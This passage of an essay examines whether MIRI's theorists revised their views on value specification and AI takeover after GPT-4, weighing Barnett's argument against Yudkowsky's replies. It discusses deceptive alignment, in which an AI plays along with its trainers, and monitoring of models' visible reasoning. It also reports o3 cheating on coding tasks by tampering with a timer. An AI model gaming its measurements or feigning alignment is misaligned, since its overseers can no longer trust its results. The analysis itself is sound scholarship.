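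Replacing a test is principled if the new test is stated before the next result. Cotra did this in 2022 when she described what would count as learning as efficiently as a person. Caplan went further by naming a test and then admitting that GPT-4's result had proved him wrong. The reader who thought AI still lacked its equivalent of the airfoil named no test. Yudkowsky's revisions were also ad hoc, since he replaced or discounted one test after another in a single conversation with Ngo.

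Critics can apply the five questions to themselves, as Garfinkel partly did in his afterthoughts on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*.

### Barnett and the problem of human values

The longest argument about whether a theorist failed to revise their views concerns alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what its makers want. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made part of that task look easier than MIRI used to say, and that Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should acknowledge this.

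His argument depends on separating three things:

- **Understanding.** The AI can work out what people value.
- **Specification.** People have something they can consult that scores outcomes about as well as a human would.
- **Caring.** The AI aims at outcomes that score well.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected understanding to be the obstacle, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. His point was about specifying those values. An AI that merely understood them might lie about them or stay silent, leaving its makers with nothing they could use. GPT-4 answers moral questions sensibly in plain text and usually does what a user means. He expected that people could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and treat its answer as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as reliable as an ordinary person.

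MIRI had made specification sound very hard. In the 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever its user specifies. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and an explosion throws her out and kills her. If he also asks for her to be alive, she might survive with terrible burns, so he has to add her health, and so on through everything he cares about. Yudkowsky concluded that the full list is finite but long.

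Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into the AI's preferences. The length of the list of values mattered because a complicated target is harder to install than a simple one. He wrote that GPT-4's good predictions helped only as smoother ball bearings would help someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of the 2007 essay, objecting that people were misrepresenting it and that its central example was not an AI at all.

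The older texts, several of which Barnett quoted at length, support something in each position.

| Text | For Barnett | For MIRI's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) | Locates the difficulty in stating everything one wants | The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it neither understands nor fails to |
| Bensinger's essay on the genie that "knows but doesn't care" | The AI is stuck with the flawed goal that its programmers wrote | It will be clever enough to understand human values fully and won't adopt them |
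| MIRI's technical agenda (written in 2014, published in 2017) | Writing out people's intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible" | An AI that can figure out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them |
| Soares's paper on value learning (2016) | Extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task" | A machine that understands its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them |
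| Soares's talk (2017) | Mickey Mouse's broom, which floods the room by filling a cauldron too literally, is "pretty realistic" | Attaching the AI's behaviour to the chosen goal is a separate problem |

Barnett is right about the history. Soares in particular presented specification and caring as two serious problems. Yudkowsky's 2024 note also describes his own essay too narrowly, since the essay sorts genies into kinds, including powerful ones that no wish makes safe. But MIRI's people are equally right that they always treated understanding as something a capable AI would have, and Barnett never denied it. Much of Yudkowsky's reply argued against a claim that Barnett had disowned in his post.

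The technical agenda also compared the problem to recognising cats, in a sentence that neither side made much of. Nobody can write down a rule for what a cat looks like, but a program can learn one from pictures, and in the same way an agent might learn values from training data. So the agenda had not claimed that specification was impossible, only that people couldn't do it by hand. GPT-4 fits the suggestion about learning values rather well.

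### How much easier is the target?

A commenter summarized the dispute in a way that Barnett accepted as fair. MIRI had said that human values are a small target because describing them takes many bits of information. Barnett replied that the description is now very short, since a programmer can write "call GPT and ask it what's good". A defender of MIRI answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others objected that a stranger on the phone would be slower and less clever than the AI and wouldn't know the context, while a language model could be part of the AI itself. The objectors seem to have had the stronger argument.

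Another commenter made a more serious point, about relative complexity. Suppose that training tends to find simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chance. The odds of getting the intended goal instead of some unwanted one are then

odds = 2^(K_unwanted − K_intended)

where K is the number of bits each goal takes to describe. If human values take 1,000 bits and an unwanted goal takes 990, the odds are about 1 to 1,000. A model that knows a lot about the world can describe everything more briefly. If it cuts both figures by 900 bits, to 100 and 90, the odds haven't changed. Barnett showed that K_intended has fallen. To conclude that alignment is easier, he would need to show that it has fallen further than K_unwanted, and GPT-4's sensible answers don't tell anyone that. The formula assumes a lot about how training works, but it explains how MIRI could accept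 Barnett's evidence and hardly move.

Defenders of MIRI also argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. A mistake about physics makes an AI worse at many things, so training corrects it. But an AI that wanted something else, and behaved well because it expected its trainers to reward that, would do just as well in training as one that cared about behaving well. The commenter 1a3orn replied that the trainers decide what to penalize, so if half the training rewards good conduct, it will penalize bad conduct as much as bad physics.

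MIRI's claim is weak on Popper's test of falsifiability, because if an AI that cares and an AI that plays along behave identically in training, no behaviour there can show that GPT-4 lacks the right preferences. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. That question is a problem for Barnett too if he wants to infer safety from good behaviour.

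Some people said what would change their minds. A reader sympathetic to MIRI said they would revise their view if developers could make language models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) without separate filters. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to come up with the indirect answers alignment researchers have since devised, such as having the AI work out what people would want if they knew more. He admitted that this tests the relevant ability only tangentially. Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad as reliably as people do.

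Evidence about whether models care about the values they can state has also come from outside the thread. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, once by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. When METR asked whether such tricks respected the user's intentions, the model answered that they did not. It could state the right values and still acted against them, as MIRI's reply would lead one to expect. But the cause was probably reinforcement learning that rewarded high scores instead of honest work, which would make this a case of the problem Barnett thought had faded, a badly chosen goal, now in the scores used for training instead of the instructions people type.

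### What late language had to do with it

Barnett guessed that MIRI once thought specification so hard because it had expected machines to understand language only just before reaching general intelligence, too late for anyone to use that understanding for alignment. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach GPT-3's or GPT-4's command of language so early, before it could match humans in general science, and said this had updated some of their models of AI.

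The argument about values is connected to the one about the human range, because if AI had gone from broken English to superintelligence in weeks, nobody would have had time to use a machine that understood instructions. People have instead had such machines for years. One commenter suggested in 2023 that developers could make an AI "think out loud" in text that people can read. The reasoning models released since 2024 do roughly this, and developers read the text to catch misbehaviour, although it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. MIRI had already shown interest in this idea through its Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI's defender in the thread granted that language models open up new research that might be slightly useful, but denied that they solve a major part of the problem.

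Yudkowsky called the arrival of AI through deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because nobody can read what a trained network is doing. He called the possibility that language models would play a central role "a small update in favor". He didn't quantify either update. He also argued that the values he would want in a superintelligence, such as a willingness to accept correction, don't appear in human text because humans don't have them. A commenter replied that people write about those ideas all the time.

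Reviewing *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* a year later, Barnett stood by its content but said his language had been careless. His simpler version was that around 2015, many people on LessWrong imagined programmers would give an AI a goal and it would pursue that goal to a literal and disastrous extreme, whereas language models usually do what people mean. Another reviewer thought the whole community had changed its mind without noticing. In his account, they believed in 2007 that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone first. By 2023 ordinary language models could do this approximately, and the predicted catastrophe had not happened. He found the denials in the thread defensive and suspected himself of the same habit. It seems fairest to say that MIRI's people had less to retract than Barnett's opening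 suggested, but more than they admitted.

### Failing to revise and having nothing to revise

Yudkowsky told Patel that GPT-4 had changed his model of intelligence "very little", and critics took this as a refusal to learn. Whether it was depends on how much his conclusions had relied on the claim he weakened. Let C be the claim that AI will cross the human range quickly, and X the conclusion that AI will kill everyone. If nothing else changes, then

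change in P(X) = change in P(C) × [P(X | C) − P(X | not C)]

Suppose two people each lower C from 90% to 30%. One gives X a probability of 98% after a fast crossing and 95% after a slow one, so their P(X) should fall by 1.8 points. The other gives 80% and 20%, so theirs should fall by 36 points. The first person can honestly report almost no change, but the second has made a mistake if they report the same.

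Several theorists held views that didn't depend on how quickly AI would cross the human range. Christiano expected a slow takeoff and still put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, so a slow crossing gave him little to revise. Bostrom's claim that minds can go far beyond Einstein's doesn't depend on when AI gets there. Drexler worries mainly about people misusing powerful AI, and that worry applies whether the crossing is fast or slow.

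Yudkowsky's case is harder because his arguments have changed. By Garfinkel's account, his estimate of about 50% in the early 2010s relied heavily on expecting a fast takeoff. If that is right, he resembled the second person at the time, and a slower crossing should have lowered his estimate by a lot. Instead, it rose to above 90%. He and Soares now say that a slow takeoff would not save us, so their P(X | not C) is very high. This is a larger revision than any of his concessions about the human range.

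He does have a reason. If deep learning is as opaque as he thinks, crossing the human range slowly with such systems could be worse than the fast crossing he once imagined, with a design that somebody understood. The reason has independent support, since researchers who disagree with him about nearly everything else also say they can't yet interpret large networks well. But he hasn't shown that it outweighs the benefit of extra years working with weaker systems.

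His probabilities of extinction given a ten-year takeoff and given a ten-day takeoff would be very useful here. If they are nearly equal, he had nothing to revise after GPT-4, and the argument should move to why he thinks a decade would help so little.
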